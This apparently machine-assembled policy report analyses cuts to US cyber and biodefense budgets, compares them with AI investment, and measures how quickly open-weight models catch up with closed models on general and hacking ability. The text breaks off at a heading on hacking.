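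Reporters disagreed about the smallest of the three published figures for the proposed CISA cut. CyberScoop's *Trump budget proposal would cut hundreds of millions more from CISA* suggested that a different baseline might explain it, while Nextgov/FCW's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* treated a nearly identical number as the net cut after transfers. The figure seems to cover only the agency's operations and support account, leaving out its two other accounts, for procurement and research. AFCEA's *U.S. Administration Proposes $707 Million Cut in CISA Programs* shows operations and support falling from $2.38 billion to $2.02 billion, a drop of about $360 million.

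The request would move about $325 million of work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats into CISA, including a national center that tracks disease outbreaks. Excluding that work gives the best measure of what would happen to cyber defense. CISA's existing programs would get about $2,160 million, some $440 million (17 percent) less than Congress gave them for 2026. The headline cut of 4.5 percent from the 2026 appropriation is much smaller because it counts the transferred work. Using CISA's total as the figure for cyber defense would also count some biodefense money as cyber spending.

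The House bill for 2027 provides $2.4 billion for CISA. Democrats called that a $250 million cut, according to CyberScoop's *Hill Dems hammer GOP for $250M CISA budget cut*. Republicans replied that they were also redirecting $100 million from past appropriations to CISA's main work. If the redirected money comes on top of the $2.4 billion, the cut is closer to $150 million. The House Appropriations Committee approved the bill 34 to 27, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Homeland Security Appropriations Act* (2026).

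Congress has so far reduced the administration's proposed cuts to CISA without rejecting them. For 2026, the president asked for a cut of almost $500 million and got a little over half of it. *Homeland Security*, a summary of the 2026 bill by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, lists $20 million for CISA to fill critical positions. The agency had just lost a large part of its staff.

### Staff losses

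CISA's workforce shrank by about a third in the 18 months to the end of March 2026, while its appropriation fell by only 9 percent between 2025 and 2026. The agency had 3,395 employees at the end of fiscal year 2024, 3,178 a year later and 2,285 at the end of March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The president's 2027 budget request would fund 2,865 positions at CISA, down from 3,732, but by March 2026 the agency already had fewer people than that. More money alone wouldn't have filled the vacancies, because new employees need security clearances and candidates have to believe that the job will last. Acting director Nick Andersen planned to hire about 300 people (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). In September about 250 prospective employees were still waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective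 hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). If all of them start work and nobody else leaves, CISA will have replaced less than a quarter of the people it lost.

Clark and Mannix (2026) warned in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* that the 2027 proposal could require 900 more layoffs. That estimate is probably too high. The request would remove 867 positions, but the trade outlet Cybersecurity Dive found that 301 were already vacant because of earlier departures, and 223 belonged to a chemical inspection program whose legal authority had lapsed. Layoffs are still likely in the programs that would close, because staff such as chemical plant inspectors can't simply move into vacant jobs that involve hunting for intruders.

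Nobody has measured how much protection the country lost with these employees. House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to find out. Three of them also introduced a bill that would require CISA to assess what staff it needs for its missions. *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026) compares this assessment to the reviews that military branches carry out. In a partial concession, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress that he planned to rebuild parts of CISA, according to GovCIO Media's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities*.

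### The argument over CISA's mission

The White House argues for the cuts in *Department of Homeland Security*, a chapter of the president's 2027 budget. It wants CISA to return to defending federal networks and making critical infrastructure more secure. It accuses the agency of working on censorship instead, and proposes to close offices for outreach and international affairs that it considers part of that effort. It also wants to end work, such as some school safety programs, that it believes state or other federal programs already do.

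The duplication argument is reasonable for school safety and bomb prevention, which have little to do with computers. The censorship argument explains very little of the $707 million cut. Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told CyberScoop that CISA was spending $2 million on countering information operations as of 2023, and the cut would be far larger even if the true figure were several times that. CyberScoop also found that the budget summary reused wording from the year before and proposed ending programs that CISA had already closed.

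The details only partly fit the stated mission. The request protects funding for federal networks fairly well, adding $66 million for procurement in a program that monitors agencies' systems. But it would heavily cut help for infrastructure owners, which the White House also includes in the "core mission." Cybersecurity Dive listed a cut of $19.3 million from a team that runs penetration tests, in which friendly hackers break into an organization's systems to find weak points. CISA expects up to 240 fewer tests as a result, a saving of about $80,000 per test. The request would also remove 71 field advisers who help local governments and utilities, end $45 million of support for training, and cut funding by three-quarters for CyberSentry, which puts intrusion sensors on infrastructure owners' networks. CISA says better technology lets it run CyberSentry for less. The request would add 53 coordinators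 to work with states and territories.

Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security company BreachLock, compared the proposal to cutting a fire department and then wondering why buildings burn. He sells security services, so he isn't a neutral judge of how much the country needs. Representative Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, has less to gain from a larger CISA, and he told Nextgov/FCW that Congress must make sure the agency has the resources it needs. According to *Democrats’ midterm sweep puts CISA cuts, intelligence disputes under scrutiny* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterm elections will bring more scrutiny of the cuts.

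### States, cities and information sharing

States and cities run courts, schools and water systems that attackers often target, and many have almost no cybersecurity staff. In 2021 Congress set aside $1 billion over four years for the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, its first large program to help them. Yearly funding peaked at $400 million in 2023 and fell to $100 million by 2025. Averaged over the four years, the program provided less than $3,000 a year for each of the country's roughly 90,000 local governments. That might pay for a few software licenses, though states could pool the money and buy services for many towns at once.

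The Federal Emergency Management Agency distributed the money, but the Congressional Research Service's list of the agency's grants has no separate line for the program in 2026 or in the 2027 request. States can spend their general homeland security grants on cyber projects, but they also use those grants for police equipment and emergency radios. Congress provided $494 million for the general grants in 2026, and the president's 2027 request would reduce that to $351 million. Federal help also comes from agencies that specialize in one industry. For instance, the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* describes an office that sends experts to deal with cyber breaches in the energy sector, but also with wildfires and earthquakes, so it is hard to say how much of the office's budget counts as cyber defense.

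Much of the cheapest help came through information-sharing centers. When attackers hit one county, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, run by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, can warn thousands of others within hours. CISA reduced its support in early 2025 and ended the funding agreement that September, after which the information-sharing center began charging membership fees. The fees keep the service running, but small governments with no security staff of their own are the most likely to drop out. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill to restore the money (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Warner unveils bill to restore cyber information-sharing program funding*). He also asked CISA whether its staff losses had weakened its support for states (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Sen. Warner probes whether cyber agency workforce cuts weakened state support*).

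A similar center for election offices lost its federal funding in early 2025. The 2026 appropriations bill restored it, but the president's 2027 request would end it again, along with CISA's election security program. Counties can't plan around a service whose funding may be cut or restored in each budget, even when its yearly cost is small by federal standards.

### Britain and the European Union

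Britain's published figures are harder to interpret than the American ones. Its 2022 National Cyber Strategy promised £2.6 billion over three years, or about £870 million a year, but that sum also covered replacing outdated government computers. In January 2026 the government announced a further plan, worth more than £210 million, to improve the security of public services. The government doesn't publish a separate budget for the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ and does much of what CISA does.

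On these numbers, Britain spends about £13 (roughly $17) per resident each year, and US civilian agencies spend about $36. The real gap is probably smaller, because the American total includes routine security spending by every civilian department, while the British total is mostly money for new programs and leaves out much of what ministries spend from their ordinary budgets.

The European Union's own budget for cyber defense is small. The EU planned to spend about €1.6 billion on cybersecurity through its Digital Europe program between 2021 and 2027, or about €230 million a year, and its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has had a budget of roughly €25 million a year. National governments spend much more, but no public table gives their combined spending using a common definition.

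The EU relies more on regulation. Its NIS2 directive requires companies in sectors such as energy, transport and health to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. When the European Commission proposed the directive in 2020, it estimated that newly covered companies would have to raise their security spending by up to 22 percent in the first years. Public budgets don't include this spending, so comparing government spending alone would make Europe look less protected than it is, at least if companies comply.

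### How much private organizations spend

In July 2025, the research firm Gartner forecast that organizations worldwide would spend $213 billion on information security that year and $240 billion in 2026. This is the best available estimate, and it covers software, services and equipment, including government purchases.

The US federal government spends $12.5 billion on cyber defense for civilian agencies and $9.1 billion for the military, which together equal about 9 percent of Gartner's figure for 2026. Including all of the military's offensive work and research raises that to only 12 percent. Nobody has a reliable total for the world's other governments. If their combined spending on cyber defense matched that of the US federal government, the public share would be about 18 percent, and private buyers would account for at least four-fifths of the spending.

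The true public share is probably lower, because government budgets include the salaries of security staff, while Gartner's total mostly leaves out the staff companies employ to protect their own systems. ISC2, a professional association, estimated that about 5.5 million people worked in cybersecurity worldwide in 2024, so the missing payroll is large. The federal figures also omit what American states and cities spend from their own taxes. Including that spending would raise the public share, but it is unlikely to be large enough to change this conclusion.

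Most large companies keep paying for their own cyber defenses when Congress cuts CISA's budget. Bank of America's chief executive said in 2021 that the bank spent more than $1 billion a year on cybersecurity, which is over a third of CISA's budget for 2026. Biodefense has no private sector of this size, so a product may lose its only funder when Congress cuts BARDA.

The worldwide total is a poor measure of protection for organizations that can't afford to buy it. The 2027 request would cut $19.3 million from penetration testing, which is less than 0.01% of Gartner's $240 billion. CISA offers these tests for free. A bank would barely notice losing one, since it can hire its own testers, but a small water utility may have no money for a replacement.

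## Investment in AI and its ratio to defense budgets

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta plan $720 billion to $740 billion of capital expenditure in 2026. That is about three times the global spending Gartner expects on information security, and about 280 times CISA's budget. People cite ratios like these as evidence that protection is falling behind AI. The ratio for the same year can be less than 10 to 1 or more than 400 to 1, depending on which AI spending and which defense budget are compared.

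### What the largest companies are building

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) puts the four companies' capital expenditure at just over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. That brought their spending since January to more than $515 billion, so they need to spend another $205 billion to $225 billion in the last quarter to meet their plans.

| $ billion | 2026 plan, as of January | 2026 plan, as of October | Spent in third quarter |
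|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 78.7 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 51.4 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 | 45.2 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | 34.9 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 | 210.2 |

Most of these plans grew during the year. Microsoft recently trimmed its plan by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late delivering data center capacity. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. The company will probably spend much of that $5 billion in 2027 instead.

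Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* puts the same companies' spending at $416 billion in 2025, up 66 percent from $251 billion in 2024. If they spend $730 billion in 2026, the middle of the October range, that will be a further increase of 75 percent. Amazon and Alphabet have told investors to expect considerably more spending in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely.

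The market research firm TrendForce uses a wider group that adds Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. It expects these nine companies to spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. In May, TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) forecast $830 billion for 2026. The 2026 forecast therefore rose by 15 percent within months, which is a reason not to put much weight on the one for 2027.

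Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. At 2026 funding levels, BARDA, Project BioShield and the pandemic influenza program would together take 17 years to receive the $38 billion needed to build one.

### Labs, investors and governments

The companies that develop leading AI models, usually called labs, also report very large sums. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80 percent more than it had forecast, as The Information first reported in *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Cash burn is what a company spends beyond what it takes in, so it understates total spending. *OpenAI expects $45bn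 cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) put the company's expected revenue for the year at $35 billion, which implies total spending of roughly $80 billion.

Anthropic's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.5 billion in the third, according to a company filing reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). At that pace it would spend $70 billion in a year, although the third quarter included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. The filing also lists $895.4 billion of spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, but these cover many years of future purchases and are not comparable with one year of CISA's budget.

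Venture funding worldwide reached $698 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, which Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) described as a record and twice the total for the same period of 2025. AI companies took almost two-thirds of the third quarter's funding, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). Their share was larger in the United States, at 82.7 percent of $515.8 billion, or about $427 billion, according to Dominguez's *Global VC Hits $698B Through Q3* (2026).

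These totals are a better measure of investors' expectations for AI than of spending on it, because a company can raise money in one year and spend it over the next five. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and raised more than $100 billion in November by selling shares to the public.

Public AI programs are much smaller, except perhaps in China. US civilian agencies spend roughly $3 billion a year on AI research. The Defense Department requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal year 2026, but that includes drones and ships as well as their software. The European Commission announced a €200 billion program called InvestAI in February 2025, of which companies and investors had pledged €150 billion. The EU's own research and digital programs put about €1 billion a year into AI. In China, Bank of America analysts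 estimated that government money would make up as much as 400 billion yuan (about $56 billion) of AI capital expenditure in 2025. That would be 13 percent of what the four American companies spent that year.

### How one dollar gets counted four times

Adding these layers together would count much of the money more than once. Suppose a pension fund invests $1 billion in a lab. The lab pays the $1 billion to Amazon for computing, and Amazon uses it to buy chips from Nvidia. The same $1 billion now appears in the venture total, the lab's expenses, Amazon's capital expenditure and Nvidia's revenue. Adding the four figures gives $4 billion, but the money has bought only $1 billion worth of chips.

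The real flows are more complicated, since Amazon buys the chips first and collects rent on them for years, but the overlap is large. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic has also agreed to pay xAI, a rival lab, up to $15 billion a year for computing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in the labs that rent from them, so some of the money returns to the company it came from.

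The simplest remedy is to count spending at only one point in the chain, and the best choice is capital expenditure, which listed companies report every quarter and which covers nearly all the hardware. Lab spending then adds only what labs don't pay to cloud companies, such as salaries. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, which leaves about $30 billion of its $80 billion for everything else. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI. Excluding that and the donation charges, its costs were about $5.5 billion, or $22 billion a year. The two labs would add about $52 billion, or 7 percent, to the $730 billion. They can be left out because the ratio is uncertain by much more than 7 percent.

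### How much of the total is AI

Amazon's capital expenditure also pays for warehouses, trucks and a satellite network. Its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter, or 65 percent. (Fitzgerald gives 73 percent, but his dollar figures don't support it.) If the 65 percent share holds for the full year, about $77 billion of Amazon's spending has little to do with AI, and excluding it lowers the four-company total to about $650 billion.

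Some of that $650 billion pays for ordinary cloud services such as storage and databases. Much of the AI hardware also does work that few people worry about. Outside estimates for mid-2025 suggest that about half of Meta's AI computing went to choosing which posts and advertisements to show, rather than to its leading models. About half of Google's goes to its cloud business, whose users include outside customers. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025.

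Applying that share to the $650 billion gives a low estimate of about $300 billion for the most advanced AI. The estimate is crude because it applies a share of the machines running in 2025 to money spent in 2026. It is probably too low, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing capacity faster than the rest of the industry. The rest of the hardware also matters for security, because some of it runs open-weight models, which attackers can use without any developer monitoring them.

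Other omissions make the $730 billion too small. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, so a total without Oracle misses at least 29 percent of it. The companies also differ in whether they count finance leases, under which a company pays for equipment over its useful life, as capital expenditure, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*. Amazon's $220 billion plan covers only cash spending, whereas Fitzgerald's figure for Amazon's third quarter includes leases.

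Price changes also distort the dollar figures. TrendForce attributed about $25 billion of Microsoft's $190 billion spending plan to more expensive components, which give Microsoft no extra computing power. Over longer periods, dollar figures understate the growth in computing power, because chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with about 1.7-fold for the four companies' capital expenditure.

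### The ratio for 2026

The table below divides three measures of AI investment by each of seven defense totals. The AI measures are the low estimate of $300 billion for the most advanced AI, the four companies' $730 billion and TrendForce's $957 billion. The defense totals are fiscal 2026 appropriations where Congress has set a separate amount. The biodefense total is the rough figure of $10 billion a year, and the military cyber totals are budget requests.

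| US defense budget | $ billion | Ratio with $300 billion | Ratio with $730 billion | Ratio with $957 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA, BioShield and pandemic influenza | 2.2 | 136 | 331 | 433 |
| CISA | 2.6 | 115 | 280 | 367 |
| The countermeasure lines above, plus the stockpile and NIAID's biodefense research | 5.4 | 55 | 135 | 177 |
| All biodefense | 10 | 30 | 73 | 96 |
| Federal cyber defense, civilian and military | 21.6 | 14 | 34 | 44 |
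| Biodefense and federal cyber defense | 31.6 | 10 | 23 | 30 |
| The same, plus other military cyber activities | 37.6 | 8 | 19 | 25 |

The 280 to 1 ratio of AI investment to CISA's budget is accurate but easy to misread. CISA gets about an eighth of federal cyber defense money, so treating its budget as the country's whole effort overstates the gap about eightfold. The 23 to 1 ratio better summarizes federal spending against both biological and cyber threats. For medical countermeasures, the 135 to 1 ratio is reasonable because there are few other buyers. A broader estimate of about $6.7 billion for civilian countermeasures would lower it to 109 to 1.

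These ratios compare worldwide AI investment with US budgets. Understanding AI (2025), a newsletter, estimated that only 70 to 75 percent of big technology companies' capital expenditure is spent in the United States. Counting only that share would lower the CISA ratio to about 200 to 1. The adjustment is useful for comparing how the country uses its resources but less useful for assessing the risk of attacks, since a criminal can use a model against a US hospital wherever the data center is.

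The ratios also compare assets that last for years with budgets that mostly pay for one year of work. Alphabet put about 65 percent of its third-quarter infrastructure spending into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years, and the rest into data centers that last seven to 40 years. If all four companies divided their spending this way and their buildings lasted 20 years, the assets they bought from 2024 to 2026 would cost about $175 billion per year of use. Using that figure would cut every ratio in the $730 billion column by about three-quarters and put CISA's at 67 to 1. Stockpiled vaccines and new laboratories also last for years, so part of the defense budget would need to be spread over years of use too.

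### How fast the gap is growing

Investors, Congress and the White House have moved in different directions since 2025. The 2027 column below uses Fitzgerald's figure of $1 trillion for AI investment and the president's budget request, and both figures could change.

| $ billion | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies' capital expenditure | 416 | 730 | 1,000 |
| CISA | 2.87 | 2.61 | 2.49 |
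| *Ratio* | *145* | *280* | *402* |
| BARDA, BioShield and pandemic influenza | 2.15 | 2.21 | 1.79 |
| *Ratio* | *194* | *331* | *558* |
| Federal cyber defense | – | 21.6 | 24.3 |
| *Ratio* | *–* | *34* | *41* |

CISA's ratio nearly doubled in a year, but the budget cut explains only a small part of the increase. If Congress had kept the agency's budget at its 2025 level, the ratio would still have reached 254 to 1. The proposed cut to countermeasures has a larger effect. It would bring the 2027 ratio for countermeasures to 558 to 1, compared with about 430 to 1 under the House bill.

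The president's 2027 request would increase federal cyber defense spending by about 13 percent, with the entire increase going to the military. The administration is moving money toward protecting the military's systems, while civilian agencies, utilities and towns get less, so CISA's budget alone is a poor guide to the federal total.

Keeping the ratio of AI investment to CISA's budget at its 2025 level of 145 to 1 would have required a budget of $5.0 billion in 2026 and would require $6.9 billion in 2027. Nobody has shown that the agency needs those amounts or that the 2025 ratio was safe. Pegging a public budget to AI investment would also be hard, because Congress rarely raises any agency's budget by 75 percent in a year, and CISA couldn't hire that quickly if it did.

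AI investment may not keep growing this fast. The investment firm Vanguard lists capital expenditure of $97 billion in 2020 and $777 billion in 2026, an eightfold increase, but the analysts' forecasts it collected level off at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. The four companies are also running short of spare cash. Fitzgerald calculated that their combined free cash flow, the money left after capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion over the latest 12 months. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more than they took in. They can borrow to keep investing, but lenders may become more cautious.

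### Does the ratio say anything about safety?

Critics point out that the comparison measures only inputs. CISA's staff losses showed that a budget does not guarantee protection, and capital expenditure can rise without any gain in capability, as it does when memory chips become more expensive. If investors lost patience and the four companies halved their spending, every ratio would halve, but nobody would be safer, because attackers could still use the models already released and the hospitals they might target would be no better protected.

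People who use the ratio can fairly argue that AI investment gives governments some advance notice of more capable AI, because companies order data centers well before they train models in them. Epoch AI describes the growth of computing as the key physical trend behind progress in leading AI models. This is a good reason to watch how fast AI investment grows, but a government that knows investment has doubled still doesn't know how much more defense to buy.

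Another criticism is that most AI investment has nothing to do with attacks. Amazon and Microsoft are investing to serve programmers, advertisers and office workers. The portion that helps attackers would equal CISA's budget if it were 0.36 percent of the $730 billion, the budget for all biodefense if it were 1.4 percent, and the federal cyber defense budget if it were 3 percent. These shares are small enough that readers could believe the real ones are higher or lower, depending on how worried they are.

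AI investment probably can't be divided into spending on attack and spending on defense, because the technology is dual-use. An attacker who rents a model, or downloads an open-weight one, gets the benefit of the whole investment for almost nothing, so it isn't reassuring that only a small part of AI spending is intended for attacks. But if attackers pay almost none of the $730 billion, that figure isn't a measure of their budget, and its ratio to the defenders' budget doesn't show who is ahead.

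Defenders use the same models, so part of the investment in AI should count toward defense. OpenAI, for example, subsidizes access for defenders of essential services. Biologists also use general-purpose AI. Epoch AI found that 17 percent of biology preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledge using large language models, nearly as many as acknowledge specialized tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. Some of that research will help with vaccines and tests.

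This objection is strong in cyber defense, where finding a flaw is often most of the work. It is weaker for a town whose water utility runs old equipment and has nobody to install the fix. It is weaker still in biodefense, because a model can suggest a vaccine in an afternoon but can't run a trial on 30,000 volunteers or build a factory. AI investment therefore makes some steps cheaper but not others, and many of the steps that remain expensive depend on public money. That may be the best reason to expect defense budgets to grow along with AI, but the right increase would depend on the cost of trials, factories and repairs rather than on how much companies invest in AI.

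Leaving out private spending distorts the cyber ratios more than any other omission. The four companies' capital expenditure is 3 times Gartner's worldwide total of $240 billion, compared with 34 or 280 times when private spending is excluded. Excluding it is defensible only when the question is about organizations that can't pay for their own defense, and the relevant budget is then the small part of CISA's money that reaches them. The omission hardly affects the biodefense ratio, which remains 73 to 1.

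If the cyber ratio tracked danger closely, attacks should have become more common as it rose. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed US adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. Anthropic had released its powerful Claude Fable 5 model around the time of the first poll. The result counts against claims that AI has already overwhelmed ordinary people's defenses. It is weak evidence about anything else, because the polls were only three months apart and a poll of individuals would miss most attacks on companies, utilities and governments. The polls also don't measure the risk of rare disasters, which are the main reason for biodefense.

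### Better denominators

The easiest alternative is to compare spending with gross domestic product (GDP). Epoch AI put the AI industry's capital expenditure at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, equal to about 3 percent of US GDP or almost 1 percent of the world's. US biodefense spending is about 0.03 percent of US GDP, and federal cyber defense spending is about 0.07 percent. Britain's £1.5 billion for biosecurity is about 0.05 percent of its GDP.

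Shares of GDP also allow a comparison between the AI boom and earlier ones, though they don't measure how much spending is needed. Understanding AI calculated that technology companies' capital expenditure had reached 1.28 percent of US GDP by the second quarter of 2025. If that pace lasted the year, the share would exceed those of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program in their peak years. Railroad investment was far larger, at about 6 percent of the economy in the 1880s by one estimate. Epoch AI's method is better for this comparison than adding up company reports because it leaves out foreign sites and Amazon's trucks. It combines national statistics on computer purchases and data center construction with Epoch AI's own estimate for networking equipment.

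Attackers' costs are a more relevant comparison, because the offense-defense balance depends on them. Ransomware gangs, which lock up an organization's data and demand money, collected about $814 million from victims in 2024, according to the analysis company Chainalysis. Gangs can't spend more than they earn for long, so their budgets were probably below that. Federal spending on cyber defense is therefore at least 26 times what these gangs can spend, yet they still get into hospitals and schools. This is probably because attacking is much cheaper than defending and because most of the federal money protects something else. The comparison leaves out foreign intelligence agencies, whose budgets are secret and may be far larger than any gang's.

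A Canadian team rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, for about $100,000 in the 2010s. The US biodefense budget is about 100,000 times that. This ratio doesn't prove that the budget is generous, because the researchers were highly skilled and their skills were probably worth more than the materials. If AI makes some of those skills cheaper, an attack could cost much less even if the $730 billion and the price of a laboratory stay the same.

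In principle, the best denominator is expected loss, the damage an event would do multiplied by its chance of happening. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion, including the value of lives lost and health damaged. Marco Marani and colleagues estimated in 2021 that a pandemic of similar impact has about a 2 percent chance of happening in any year. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of $320 billion a year, 32 times the $10 billion biodefense budget. Doubling that budget would pay for itself if it reduced the expected loss by a little more than 3 percent.

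Both inputs are uncertain. If the yearly chance were 1 percent instead of 2 percent, the expected loss would halve, and the extra $10 billion would have to prevent about 6 percent of it. But unlike the investment ratio, this calculation depends on the size of the risk. If AI raised the yearly chance from 2 percent to 3 percent, the expected loss would grow by $160 billion, while a change in the price of memory chips could change the ratio without changing the risk. Nobody has a good estimate of how much AI changes that chance. Setting a budget would also require an estimate of how much loss each extra dollar would prevent, which "Economic models of how much to spend on defense" covers.

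The gap looks smaller for cyberattacks. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the US economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. Federal spending on cyber defense in 2026 equals between a fifth and two-fifths of that, and private buyers spend far more. Losses have probably grown since 2016, though. People reported $16.6 billion in internet crime losses to the FBI in 2024, but much of that was fraud that firewalls would not have stopped, and many companies never report their losses from attacks.

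## How fast offensive capability spreads

People can use closed models only through the developer's service. In 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about four months on general tests and four to seven months on hacking. Nobody has measured the lag as carefully for biology, where lack of laboratory skill seems to hold novices back more than lack of access to a model.

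### How a capability leaves the lab

Offensive capability spreads most visibly when a developer that has caught up releases an open-weight model. In 2026 most of the strongest open-weight models came from Chinese companies such as Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that running a model privately could transform criminal hacking by letting one person direct a team of AI agents through every stage of a break-in, with no developer watching.

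A given capability also becomes cheaper to build. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. Combined with the 30 percent yearly gain in chips' cost-effectiveness, that trend would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to about $27 million after one year and $2 million after three. Across the plausible range, the three-year figure runs from $0.3 million to $8 million. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August, with roughly a tenth of GPT-5's estimated computing power, though that estimate is speculative.

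Running costs fall too. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute compared models of similar hacking ability on tasks that both solved every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. The largest open-weight models still need expensive servers, though an attacker can rent one. Moonshot's Kimi site lists K3.1 Pro in the three-trillion-parameter class, far too big for a home computer. Smaller models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the leading models' performance within a year, according to a 2025 finding listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

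Theft can end the lag at once. Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted the parameters online about a week later. If thieves took a model that a lab had not yet released, the public would get no warning.

Copying a model's outputs, known as distillation, is slower but doesn't require a break-in. A developer sends a leading model millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Distillation may transfer some skills better than others. The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible reason why Moonshot's Kimi K3 did worse on hacking than on other tests. This is plausible because safeguards stop leading models from answering many questions about attacks, leaving fewer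 answers to copy.

### Measuring the lag

All the measurements below compare an open-weight model with earlier closed models and count the time between them. They use different tests and different definitions of catching up.

On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best open-weight models lagged the leading closed models by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. For each day in the 2026 period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the leading closed model was not significantly better.

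The rule for "not significantly better" is lenient. Epoch AI re-estimates the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and an open-weight model counts as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of them. For example, Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148 to 159. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5, so the two models could be equal. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag grew from four months to six. Six months is closer to what most people mean by catching up, but a government planning its defenses has reason to use the shorter estimate.

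In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a different index and a simpler rule. For each major open-weight release, he measured the time from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score to when the open model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Lag at release (days) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
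| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

An open-weight model's lag is shortest on the day it is released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. No better open-weight model had appeared by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Epoch AI's daily average includes this growth between releases. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December, was about three months further behind than Kimi, so restricting only American releases would have done little to lengthen the lag.

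Public benchmarks probably overstate the ability of open-weight models, because developers may tune these models harder to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag closed ones by eight to ten months on benchmarks with private questions, but only four to six months on public ones. Raschka noted that labs may also reach a given score privately before they release anything. That would make the true lag longer, but the extra time helps defenders only if the lab tells someone.

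Old tests also become too easy to separate the best models, which makes comparisons across several years less reliable. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, warned against measuring the lag over time with one fixed set of benchmarks. The rise from three to four months in Epoch AI's average is small compared with these uncertainties.

### Hacking

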